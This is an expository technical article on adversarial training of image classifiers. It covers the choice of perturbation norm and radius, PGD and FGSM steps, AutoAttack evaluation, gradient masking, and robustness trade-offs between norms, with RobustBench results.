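# Choosing the Perturbation Norm and Allocating the Budget in Adversarial Training

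## What adversarial training does and what has to be chosen

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to its input do not change its answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a label such as "horse" or "truck" to a picture. In ordinary training, the classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures. Adversarial training first uses a search procedure to alter each picture, within a set limit, to raise the classifier's error as much as it can. The classifier then learns from the altered picture under its original label.

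### Adversarial examples

Adversarial training addresses a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a different label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label assorted photographs "ostrich" with changes averaging 0.0065 on that scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They called the altered inputs adversarial examples.

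Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough noise to handwritten digits to make them hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation left none classified correctly. Many adversarial examples built for one network also misled others, including networks trained on different images.

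*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every input number by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, or coordinates. With ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) and an average weight size of 0.01, the attacker moves the sum by 0.96 while changing each coordinate by only about 3% of its range.

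Deep networks are not linear, so for them this is a hypothesis. The best evidence for it is that the attack it suggests works. A network trained normally on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images that Goodfellow and colleagues altered by this rule. After training on a mixture of clean and altered images, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. Training instead on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The alterations help because the search computes them against the model.

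### The min-max objective

A model's loss is a number that grows as its predictions get worse, and ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the same form, with a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big( \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big)$$

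Here x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and δ is the perturbation, a list of changes to the image's coordinates. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and it defines the threat model, the changes the classifier should withstand. For each image, the inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on these perturbed images, averaged over the data (E).

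If training drove this quantity close to zero, no allowed perturbation could change the model's answer on that data. That guarantee depends on solving the inner problem exactly, which nobody can do for a large network. Mądry and colleagues argued that an approximation is good enough. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at widely separated points with nearly the same loss. One gradient search is therefore unlikely to miss a perturbation with much higher loss that another gradient search would find, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

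For the outer problem, they relied on Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory. It implies that, for a smooth loss, an update computed at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss, so training can treat the perturbed image as an ordinary training image. Real networks break the theorem's assumptions because their loss has kinks and the search finds only an approximate maximum. The support for this shortcut is therefore experimental, in that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

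Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unchanged images with ordinary training but only 87.3% with adversarial training. Very small networks sometimes learned nothing when trained against a strong attack and gave every input the same label.

### Measuring a perturbation

The usual way to define S is to pick a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a radius ε, and to allow every perturbation no larger than ε. Four norms are common in this literature. The table gives the shape of the allowed set under each norm when an input has two coordinates, and the size each norm assigns to a perturbation that moves all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by ε.

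| Measure | In words | Formula | Allowed set in two dimensions | Size if all 3,072 coordinates move by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest single change | $\max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | square with sides of 2ε | ε |
| L2 | Euclidean length | $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ | disc of radius ε | about 55.4 ε |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | $\sum_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$ | diamond with its corners on the axes | 3,072 ε |
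| L0 | number of coordinates changed | count of $\delta_i \neq 0$ | the two axes, if one change is allowed | 3,072 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size unchanged. For the other three norms, at the same ε, the L1 diamond fits inside the L2 disc, which fits inside the L-infinity square. A radius therefore has to be stated with its norm, especially in high dimensions, where these regions differ most. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that a perturbation that uses the whole L-infinity limit has Euclidean length ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates. That length is about 1.4ε in two dimensions and 55ε in 3,072.

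For images, the perturbed input must lie within ε of the original and also be a valid image, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) includes both conditions in its definition of a threat model.

### One training iteration with PGD

The standard tool for the inner maximisation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (here it climbs the loss, despite the name). For an L-infinity limit each step is

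$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The search starts at a random point inside the allowed set. It then computes the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each coordinate. The sign of each derivative gives the direction in which a small change to that coordinate raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so each coordinate moves by the same step size α. If the step leaves the allowed set, the projection Π moves the result to the nearest allowed point.

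The example below works through one step by hand on three coordinates. It uses the 0–255 pixel scale, with the radius of 8 and step size of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

| | Coordinate A | Coordinate B | Coordinate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 252 | 60 |
| Range the radius allows | 112 to 128 | 244 to 260 | 52 to 68 |
| Random start | 127 | 254 | 57 |
| Sign of the input gradient | + | + | − |
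| After the step | 129 | 256 | 55 |
| After projection | 128 | 256 | 55 |
| After clipping to 0–255 | 128 | 255 | 55 |

Projection pulls A back to its limit. B is within its limit but brighter than white, so clipping lowers it. C keeps its full step. With an L2 limit, projection instead shrinks every coordinate in the same proportion if the perturbation as a whole is too long. For example, a perturbation of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so projecting it to a radius of 0.5 gives (0.3, 0.4). Clipping afterwards never breaks the limit, because it can only bring the image closer to the original.

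After the last step, the computer holds the perturbed image fixed, calculates its loss with the original label, and updates the model's parameters. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps per image and trained on perturbed images alone. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study of small images of clothing, took 20 steps, each a quarter of the radius, and weighted the clean and perturbed losses equally. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single sign step of the full radius.

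### How robustness is measured, and mismeasured

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and is meaningful only when reported with the attack, norm and radius. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An attack can miss harmful perturbations, so each of these figures is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and weak attacks overstate it.

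Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the tuning of attacks out of researchers' hands. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, the usual training loss. This version of PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels. (Logits are the raw scores a classifier gives to each label.)
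- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores and no gradients.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

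Some of the broken defences had not only been poorly evaluated but also suffered from gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients gave an attacker no useful direction even though harmful perturbations existed. This can happen when a classifier is nearly certain of its answer, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero and PGD stops making progress. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces that certainty without changing any decision. Croce and Hein designed the second AutoAttack loss so that this constant cancels. One model in their test had a clean accuracy of 93.52%, which fell to 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and to 0.00% with the second loss.

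Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year relied on masked gradients. These defences used operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, or computations so deep that gradients vanished or exploded. Athalye and his colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. They judged that PGD-based adversarial training did not mask gradients.

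They also listed five symptoms: one-step attacks beat iterative ones; attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with it; random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses; a larger radius does not make attacks more successful; and an attack with no limit still fails on some images. The last is easy to check, because an attacker who can change every pixel arbitrarily can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a network that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a radius of 255/255, which allows any change to the image.

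A defence that shows none of these symptoms may still be masking gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a defence that passed all five checks even though its apparent robustness came mainly from masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the evaluation literature, cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, also masks gradients under some settings of batch size and learning rate. When a new way of allocating the perturbation gains a few points against PGD alone, masking remains a plausible explanation until stronger and more varied attacks confirm the gain.

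### An equal limit and a full step

An L-infinity constraint gives every pixel the same limit, ε. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* that most work on adversarial training assumes this without discussion. The limit is only a maximum, so a perturbation can change every pixel by ε or change one pixel by ε and leave the rest alone.

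The step rule determines whether every pixel uses its full allowance. Unless clipping intervenes, FGSM moves each coordinate by exactly ε, even where the input gradient is close to zero, so the perturbed input lands on a corner of the square. Suppose two coordinates have gradients of 0.9 and 0.1 and each may move by 1. The sign step moves both by 1 and raises the loss, to a first approximation, by 1.0. A step proportional to the gradient moves them by 1 and 0.11 and raises the loss by 0.91. Both steps obey the same limit, but the proportional step leaves most of the second coordinate's allowance unused. PGD with small sign steps falls between the two, because a coordinate whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and may end well inside its limit.

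The equal limit and the sign step also have separate justifications. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the equal limit on the grounds that 8-bit images don't record differences below 1/255 in any coordinate, so a classifier should not react to them. This argument is weaker at a radius of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues adopted the sign step because it made the step size easier to choose. An experiment can keep the equal limit and change the step, or keep the sign step and give pixels unequal limits, but the results of one change are not evidence about the other.

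### The choices in order

Anyone setting up adversarial training has six things to settle. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network supplies a concrete setting for each.

1. The norm decides the shape of the allowed set. They used L-infinity.
2. The radius decides its size: 8/255.
3. The step rule turns an input gradient into a movement. Theirs was a sign step of 2/255.
4. The number of steps, seven in their case, largely decides the cost, because each step needs a further pass forward and backward through the network.
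5. Limits per pixel may be equal or may follow a budget map, a list with a separate limit for each coordinate. They kept them equal.
6. Limits per example may also differ. They gave every training image the same radius, whether the network classified it by a wide margin or only just.

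## Choosing the norm and the radius

The choice of norm and radius comes first because it defines the perturbations that the classifier must withstand. Different norms let an attacker change the input in different ways.

### What each norm allows

An L-infinity limit caps the change to each coordinate separately. At a radius of 8/255, an attacker may shift all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The result usually looks like the original with a faint grain. This norm suits disturbances that are weak but spread across the whole input.

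An L2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change some coordinates more by changing others less. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of half the brightness range in one coordinate, 8/255 in each of 254 coordinates, or about 2.3/255 in each of the 3,072 coordinates. Doubling the change to a coordinate quadruples its contribution to the sum. The argument for L2 is that the evidence for a label is often in one part of a picture, and an attacker who knows this will concentrate the change there.

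L1 penalises concentrated changes less than L2 does, because doubling a change only doubles how much of the budget it uses. With an L1 radius of 12, an attacker can turn four pixels from black to white (three colour values each) or move every coordinate by about 1/255. L0 counts the changed coordinates regardless of how much each one changes, which fits a small sticker, a scratch on the lens or a few dead sensor pixels. Work on L0 attacks often counts pixels instead of coordinates, so one changed pixel may mean three changed numbers.

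### Why L-infinity became the default

Much of the preference for L-infinity comes from convenience. Under this norm, the best single step against a linear model is a step along the sign of the gradient, and projection only requires clipping each coordinate to its own range. Goodfellow and colleagues also gave the norm an early justification with their 8-bit argument, at least for very small radii.

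Habit then reinforced the choices researchers had made for convenience. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* began in 2020 with L-infinity and L2 because researchers had studied these two norms most. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's four leaderboards, 166 of them on the three that use L-infinity. Anyone with a new training method needs earlier results to compare it with, and most of those results use L-infinity at 8/255 or 4/255. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still train at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with ten PGD steps of 2/255, and at 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

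### The objection that no norm tracks perception

None of these norms measures how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but changes some pixel values by nearly their full range where dark and light areas meet. A perturbation with a small norm, meanwhile, can be plainly visible on a smooth patch of sky. appliedAI, a German organisation that reviews machine-learning research, cites work showing both kinds of mismatch.

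Real attackers also have little reason to keep their changes invisible. In a 2018 paper summarised in the online essay *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and three co-authors looked for a realistic attack that required an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example. A driver can defeat a speed camera by coating the number plate with a clear spray that overexposes the photograph. Someone on a watch list can wear a good mask. An attacker can also feed the system ordinary inputs until it makes a mistake. Gilmer and his co-authors add that the best defences against norm-bounded attacks more or less optimise the chosen norm directly and don't seem to carry over to other threats.

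Defenders of the norm usually accept most of this and treat it as a minimal test. If a change that no one would notice switches the label from "horse" to "truck", the classifier has failed under any sensible definition of "the same picture". Passing the test shows much less than failing it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared robust ImageNet models with human judgements and found that a robust model does not necessarily categorize images as people do. All of those models were trained with an L-infinity radius of 4/255, and 17 of them came from the upper part of the public leaderboard.

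A measure closer to human vision would answer the objection more directly. Three candidates are:

- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images.
- The Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. It therefore treats a small shift as a small change.
- LPIPS, which passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations inside. Of the measures that appliedAI compared, this one agreed best with human judgements.

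LPIPS relies on a neural network that is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. appliedAI tested this by attacking an image classifier, VGG-16, with L-infinity PGD at a radius of 0.05. The attack made VGG-16 misclassify 99% of the images, but the same perturbations, randomly reassigned to other images, fooled it only 7.2% of the time. The two sets look about equally noisy, so a metric that matched human perception should score them alike, but LPIPS built on VGG-16 gave the successful attacks larger distances from their originals. With AlexNet in place of VGG-16, the difference almost disappeared for PGD attacks, but attacks under a Wasserstein limit still distorted the scores. appliedAI concluded that comparing attacks fairly still requires asking people.

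Computation time is a second obstacle. The two Wasserstein attacks in the same test took 329 and 902 seconds per batch of 64 images. At the faster rate, attacking 10,000 images once would take about 14 hours, and adversarial training repeats the attack on every image in every pass over the data. The ordinary norms therefore remain the practical choice for training at scale.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

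A perturbation that changes all d coordinates by the full L-infinity radius has an L2 length of √d times that radius. Conversely, an attacker who spreads a full L2 radius evenly changes each coordinate by that radius divided by √d. The table applies both conversions to the usual radii.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388.0 |
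| Usual L-infinity radius | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| L2 length when every coordinate moves by that radius | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Usual L2 radius | 0.5 | 3 |
| The L2 radius spread evenly, per coordinate | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |
| Coordinates that can move by the full L-infinity radius within the L2 radius | 254 (8%) | 36,576 (24%) |

A perturbation that changes every input coordinate by the full L-infinity radius has an L2 norm about 3.5 times the usual L2 radius on CIFAR-10 and about twice the usual L2 radius on ImageNet.

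The conversions also show which guarantees carry over from one norm to the other. A classifier that withstands every L2 change of length 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image also withstands every L-infinity change of 2.3/255, because none of those changes has an L2 length above 0.5. Much less carries over in the other direction. Withstanding every L-infinity change of 8/255 guarantees safety only against L2 changes of length up to 8/255, about 0.03, since a longer one could change a single coordinate by more than 8/255. Whether training under one norm helps in practice against another has to be tested experimentally.

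### Why equal length does not mean equal difficulty

Setting the L2 radius to √d times the L-infinity radius equalises the greatest possible length of the perturbations, but it favours the L2 attacker. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) use this rule in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* for what they call a fair comparison. On CIFAR-10, it pairs an L-infinity radius of 8/255 with an L2 radius of 1.74. That L2 region contains every perturbation the L-infinity attacker could use and many more, including one that turns a whole pixel from black to white (length √3, or 1.73).

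How much the extra freedom helps the attacker depends on the model. In a linear score where k coordinates have the same weight w and the others have zero weight, an L-infinity attacker with radius ε can change the score by εkw. An L2 attacker with radius r can change it by r√k·w by spreading the perturbation equally across the k coordinates. The table compares these changes at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, in multiples of w.

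| Coordinates that carry weight | Change under L-infinity, 8/255 | Change under L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 254 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 3,072 | 96.4 | 27.7 |

The L2 limit of 0.5 is the harder test when a model has fewer than 254 influential coordinates, even though its perturbations are shorter than an L-infinity perturbation that changes every coordinate by the maximum amount. Above 254, the L-infinity limit is harder, so no conversion factor can make the two norms equally hard for every model.

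For the image classifiers trained so far, the usual L-infinity radius is clearly harder than the usual L2 radius. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained the same large architecture under each norm without extra data. On RobustBench, the L-infinity version has a clean accuracy of 85.29% and a robust accuracy of 57.14%, while the L2 version has 90.90% and 74.50%.

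Two attacks with the same norm and radius can differ widely in strength. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked small networks that classify handwritten digits, using FGSM and a second attack that divided the input gradient by its largest entry and multiplied by ε. Both attacks stay within the same L-infinity limit, but the second moved only the most influential coordinate the full distance and left most of its allowance unused. At the same ε, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the second attack.

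### The best published results at the standard radii

The table gives the leading results on RobustBench. Robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 L-infinity row follows the leaderboard's own ranking. The other two rows come from Bunzel, who picked the highest AutoAttack figure on each leaderboard.

| Threat model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Network | Approximate parameters | Year |
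|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 267 million | 2024 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 200 million | 2024 |

There is no ImageNet leaderboard for L2. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on the benchmark dated from 2024.

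MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Its apparent gains disappear in the three cases below when the attack is adapted to it. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, the WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would put it first. The adapted attack lowers that to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. A second CIFAR-10 entry falls from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for its unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench reports a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% without MeanSparse. The L2 and ImageNet figures in the table come from AutoAttack alone, so the true values may be a few points lower.

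Extra data accounts for much of the progress on CIFAR-10. The first-ranked network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset's 50,000 training photographs. Among the entries RobustBench lists without extra real or synthetic images, the best has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, nearly 16 points lower. It is also a smaller network, so data alone may not explain the whole gap. On ImageNet, by contrast, Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust models as trained without additional data.

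The leaderboard omits the results of *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which describes adversarial training of ViT-g, a network with about a billion parameters, on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. The trained model beat the earlier ImageNet records by 11.4 percentage points under L-infinity, 14.2 under L2 and 12.9 under L1. The earlier L-infinity record was just under 60%, so the new one is about 71%, well above the leading entry in the table.

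Robustness still reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a closely related architecture. On average, the robust model's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 under L2, 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because no one had published a figure for the exact one.

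### What a larger training radius does to accuracy

A small calculation shows why clean accuracy tends to fall as the training radius grows. Suppose the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. Each example has one strong coordinate, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. It also has a hundred weak coordinates, each equal to 0.3 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak coordinates reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, so their average has the right sign in 99.9% of examples. This setup simplifies one by Tsipras and colleagues (2019), whose analysis Bunzel cites for the view that the trade-off is inherent.

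An L-infinity attacker with radius ε can shift the average of the weak coordinates by ε, but can't change the sign of the strong coordinate unless ε reaches 1. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the weak coordinates and of one that relies on the strong coordinate.

| Radius at test time | Accuracy using the weak coordinates | Accuracy using the strong coordinate |
|---|---|---|
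| 0 (clean) | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 50.0% | 90% |

Training at a radius of 0.1 favours the weak coordinates, which give 97.7% accuracy at that radius, compared with 90% for the strong one. Training at 0.2 favours the strong coordinate. The larger training radius therefore lowers clean accuracy by 9.9 points and accuracy at a test radius of 0.1 by 7.7 points, but raises accuracy by 5.9 points at 0.2 and 40 points at 0.3. A classifier trained for a small radius can fail badly at a larger one, while a classifier trained for a large radius loses accuracy on milder tests, where the extra protection isn't needed. Real networks combine evidence, so they shift gradually from weak to strong coordinates as the training radius grows, rather than switching abruptly as in this example.

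Mądry and colleagues saw part of this pattern when they attacked trained networks at several radii. Accuracy at radii below the training radius was at least as high as at the training radius. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the test radius passed the training radius. Even small mismatches could affect a ranking, so RobustBench marks seven CIFAR-10 entries that used a radius of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

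*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that robust accuracy falls quickly when the training and test radii grow together. The results are for a small residual network trained with ten-step PGD and evaluated with AutoAttack.

| L-infinity radius | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.95% | 23.78% |
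| 12/255 | 33.30% | 15.61% |
| 16/255 | 22.29% | 10.93% |
| 32/255 | 11.48% | 4.13% |

A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100 under any attack. At 32/255, the CIFAR-10 network is hardly better than that. Each row of the table is both a different training run and a harder test than the row above it, so the accuracies don't show that training at 16/255 protects less well against attacks of 16/255 than training at 8/255 does.

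Published networks also show the loss of clean accuracy, although comparisons that vary only the radius are less common on the leaderboards. RobustBench includes two networks of the same architecture from the Robustness library, a 2019 software package. The one trained for L2 changes of 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 90.83%, and the one trained for the harder L-infinity limit of 8/255 has 87.03%.

### When the radius changes the true class

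Adversarial training assumes that the original label still applies to the perturbed image, which is false when the radius is large enough. An L-infinity attacker can darken a pale object by ε and lighten the background by ε, which erases any contrast up to 2ε. At 8/255, that is 16 brightness steps, enough to hide a pale bird against a pale sky. If the bird is erased, training teaches the classifier to label empty sky as "bird". At 32/255, the attacker can erase differences of up to 64 steps, a quarter of the whole range.

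At an ℓ∞ radius of 128/255, an attacker can turn every possible image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that grey image a single label, so on ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. At a smaller radius ε, if two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every coordinate, an attacker can turn either one into the image halfway between them, so no classifier can be robustly correct on both.

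Even at the standard radius of 8/255, some attacks produce images that no longer fit their original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which produced the first-ranked CIFAR-10 network, extrapolated from training runs of different sizes and showed attacked images to people. It estimated that robust accuracy and human accuracy would both level off near 90% because of these images. If the estimate is right, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can still rise from about 74% to about 90%, and the last ten points are not worth pursuing.

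Anyone who wants a non-standard radius can check it before training by attacking a robust model on a sample of images at that radius and asking people to label the perturbed images. If people disagree with the original labels, the radius is too large for those images. The model must be robust because attacks on an ordinary one usually look like noise and rarely change the features that people use.

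### Raising the radius during training

Training at the full radius from the start can prevent a network from learning, as happened to the very small networks of Mądry and colleagues that gave every image the same label. This outcome is stable under the usual cross-entropy loss. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every image has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, and no attack can raise it. A network early in training that relies on easily altered features may have a much higher loss under attack, so each update pushes it back toward ignoring the image.

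A radius schedule avoids this by starting with easy perturbations. In its simplest form the radius grows in a straight line and then stays constant:

$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon_{\max}\,\min(1,\, t/T)$$

Here t is the current epoch (one pass over the training data) and T is the epoch at which the radius reaches its final value. With a final radius of 8/255 and T = 20, the network trains at 2/255 in epoch 5 and at 4/255 in epoch 10. At first, evidence that is only slightly robust is enough to bring the loss below 2.30, so the network has already learned something it can use when the attack grows stronger. The step size should grow with the radius. A step of 2/255 is a quarter of the final radius, but in epoch 5 it would move a coordinate from its original value to the limit in a single step.

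The network also needs enough training time at the final radius, because its accuracy can fall quickly at radii larger than those it trained on. A radius schedule can help the network reach a solution that training at the final radius from the start would miss, but a schedule can't fix a final radius so large that perturbed inputs no longer match their labels.

Leaderboard results offer only weak evidence on how much a gradual start helps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening* (2020) used a closely related idea, making the attack harder as training went on. Its network has a clean accuracy of 86.84% and a robust accuracy of 50.72% on RobustBench. The entry for Mądry and colleagues, with the same architecture, has 87.14% and 44.04%. The two training runs also differ in other ways, so the 6.7-point gap in robust accuracy cannot be attributed to the gradual start alone.

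## Training for more than one norm

An attacker can use a norm that the defender did not train for. To measure how well training for one norm protects against others, Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 separately for each of three norms. They then attacked every version under all three norms with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack. The table gives averages over three training runs.

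| Trained for | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

L2 robustness is fairly easy to get without training for it. Under L2, the network trained for L1 is only 3.8 points behind the one trained for L2. Robustness to both L-infinity and L1 is harder to get, because training against one produces few perturbations that resemble the other's. On ImageNet, a larger network trained for L-infinity at 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 29.8% under that norm, 17.7% under L2 at a radius of 2, and 0.0% under L1 at a radius of 255.

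The last column is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack. It can't exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, and it falls below it when different attacks succeed on different images. An average over the norms can hide a complete failure. The L-infinity network averages 38.0% and the L2 network 40.5%, but their union accuracies are 6.3% and 20.9%. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy, so its figures are not comparable with the ones here.

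### Why robustness to one norm can cost robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting no classifier can withstand both L-infinity and L1 attacks. The setting is the general form of the earlier example with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

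where α is a positive constant. The earlier example had $p_0 = 0.9$, d = 100 and η = 0.3. The theorem concerns an L-infinity attacker with radius 2η (here 0.6) and an L1 attacker with radius 2. For every classifier, the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The table shows what happens to two natural classifiers.

| Classifier relies on | Clean | L-infinity, 0.6 | L1, 2 |
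|---|---|---|---|
| The strong coordinate | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| The average of the weak coordinates | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The L1 attacker, with a budget of 2, can reverse the strong coordinate, but spreading that budget over a hundred weak coordinates moves their average by only 0.02. The L-infinity attacker can reverse that average but not the strong coordinate.

No classifier can have low error against both attackers. On a positive example, the L-infinity attacker can lower every weak coordinate by 2η, which gives the weak coordinates a mean of −η and leaves the strong coordinate at +1 in 90% of cases. On a negative example, the weak coordinates already have a mean of −η, and the L1 attacker can reverse the strong coordinate so that it is +1 in 90% of cases. The two attacked inputs therefore follow the same distribution. If the classifier answers "positive" on a fraction p of such inputs,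 it is wrong on a fraction p of the attacked negative examples and 1 − p of the attacked positive ones. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the error rates under the two attacks add up to at least 1.

The conflict depends on the radii. If the L-infinity radius is 0.1 instead of 0.6, the weak coordinates give 97.7% accuracy under L-infinity and 99.7% under L1, so one classifier handles both attacks. With more weak coordinates, a smaller L-infinity radius is enough to cause the conflict. For d = 10,000 and the same α, that radius, 2η, is 0.06. Tramèr and Boneh also proved a nearly equal bound for L-infinity combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. They added that training two separate networks may not solve the problem, because an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, can be robust to neither.

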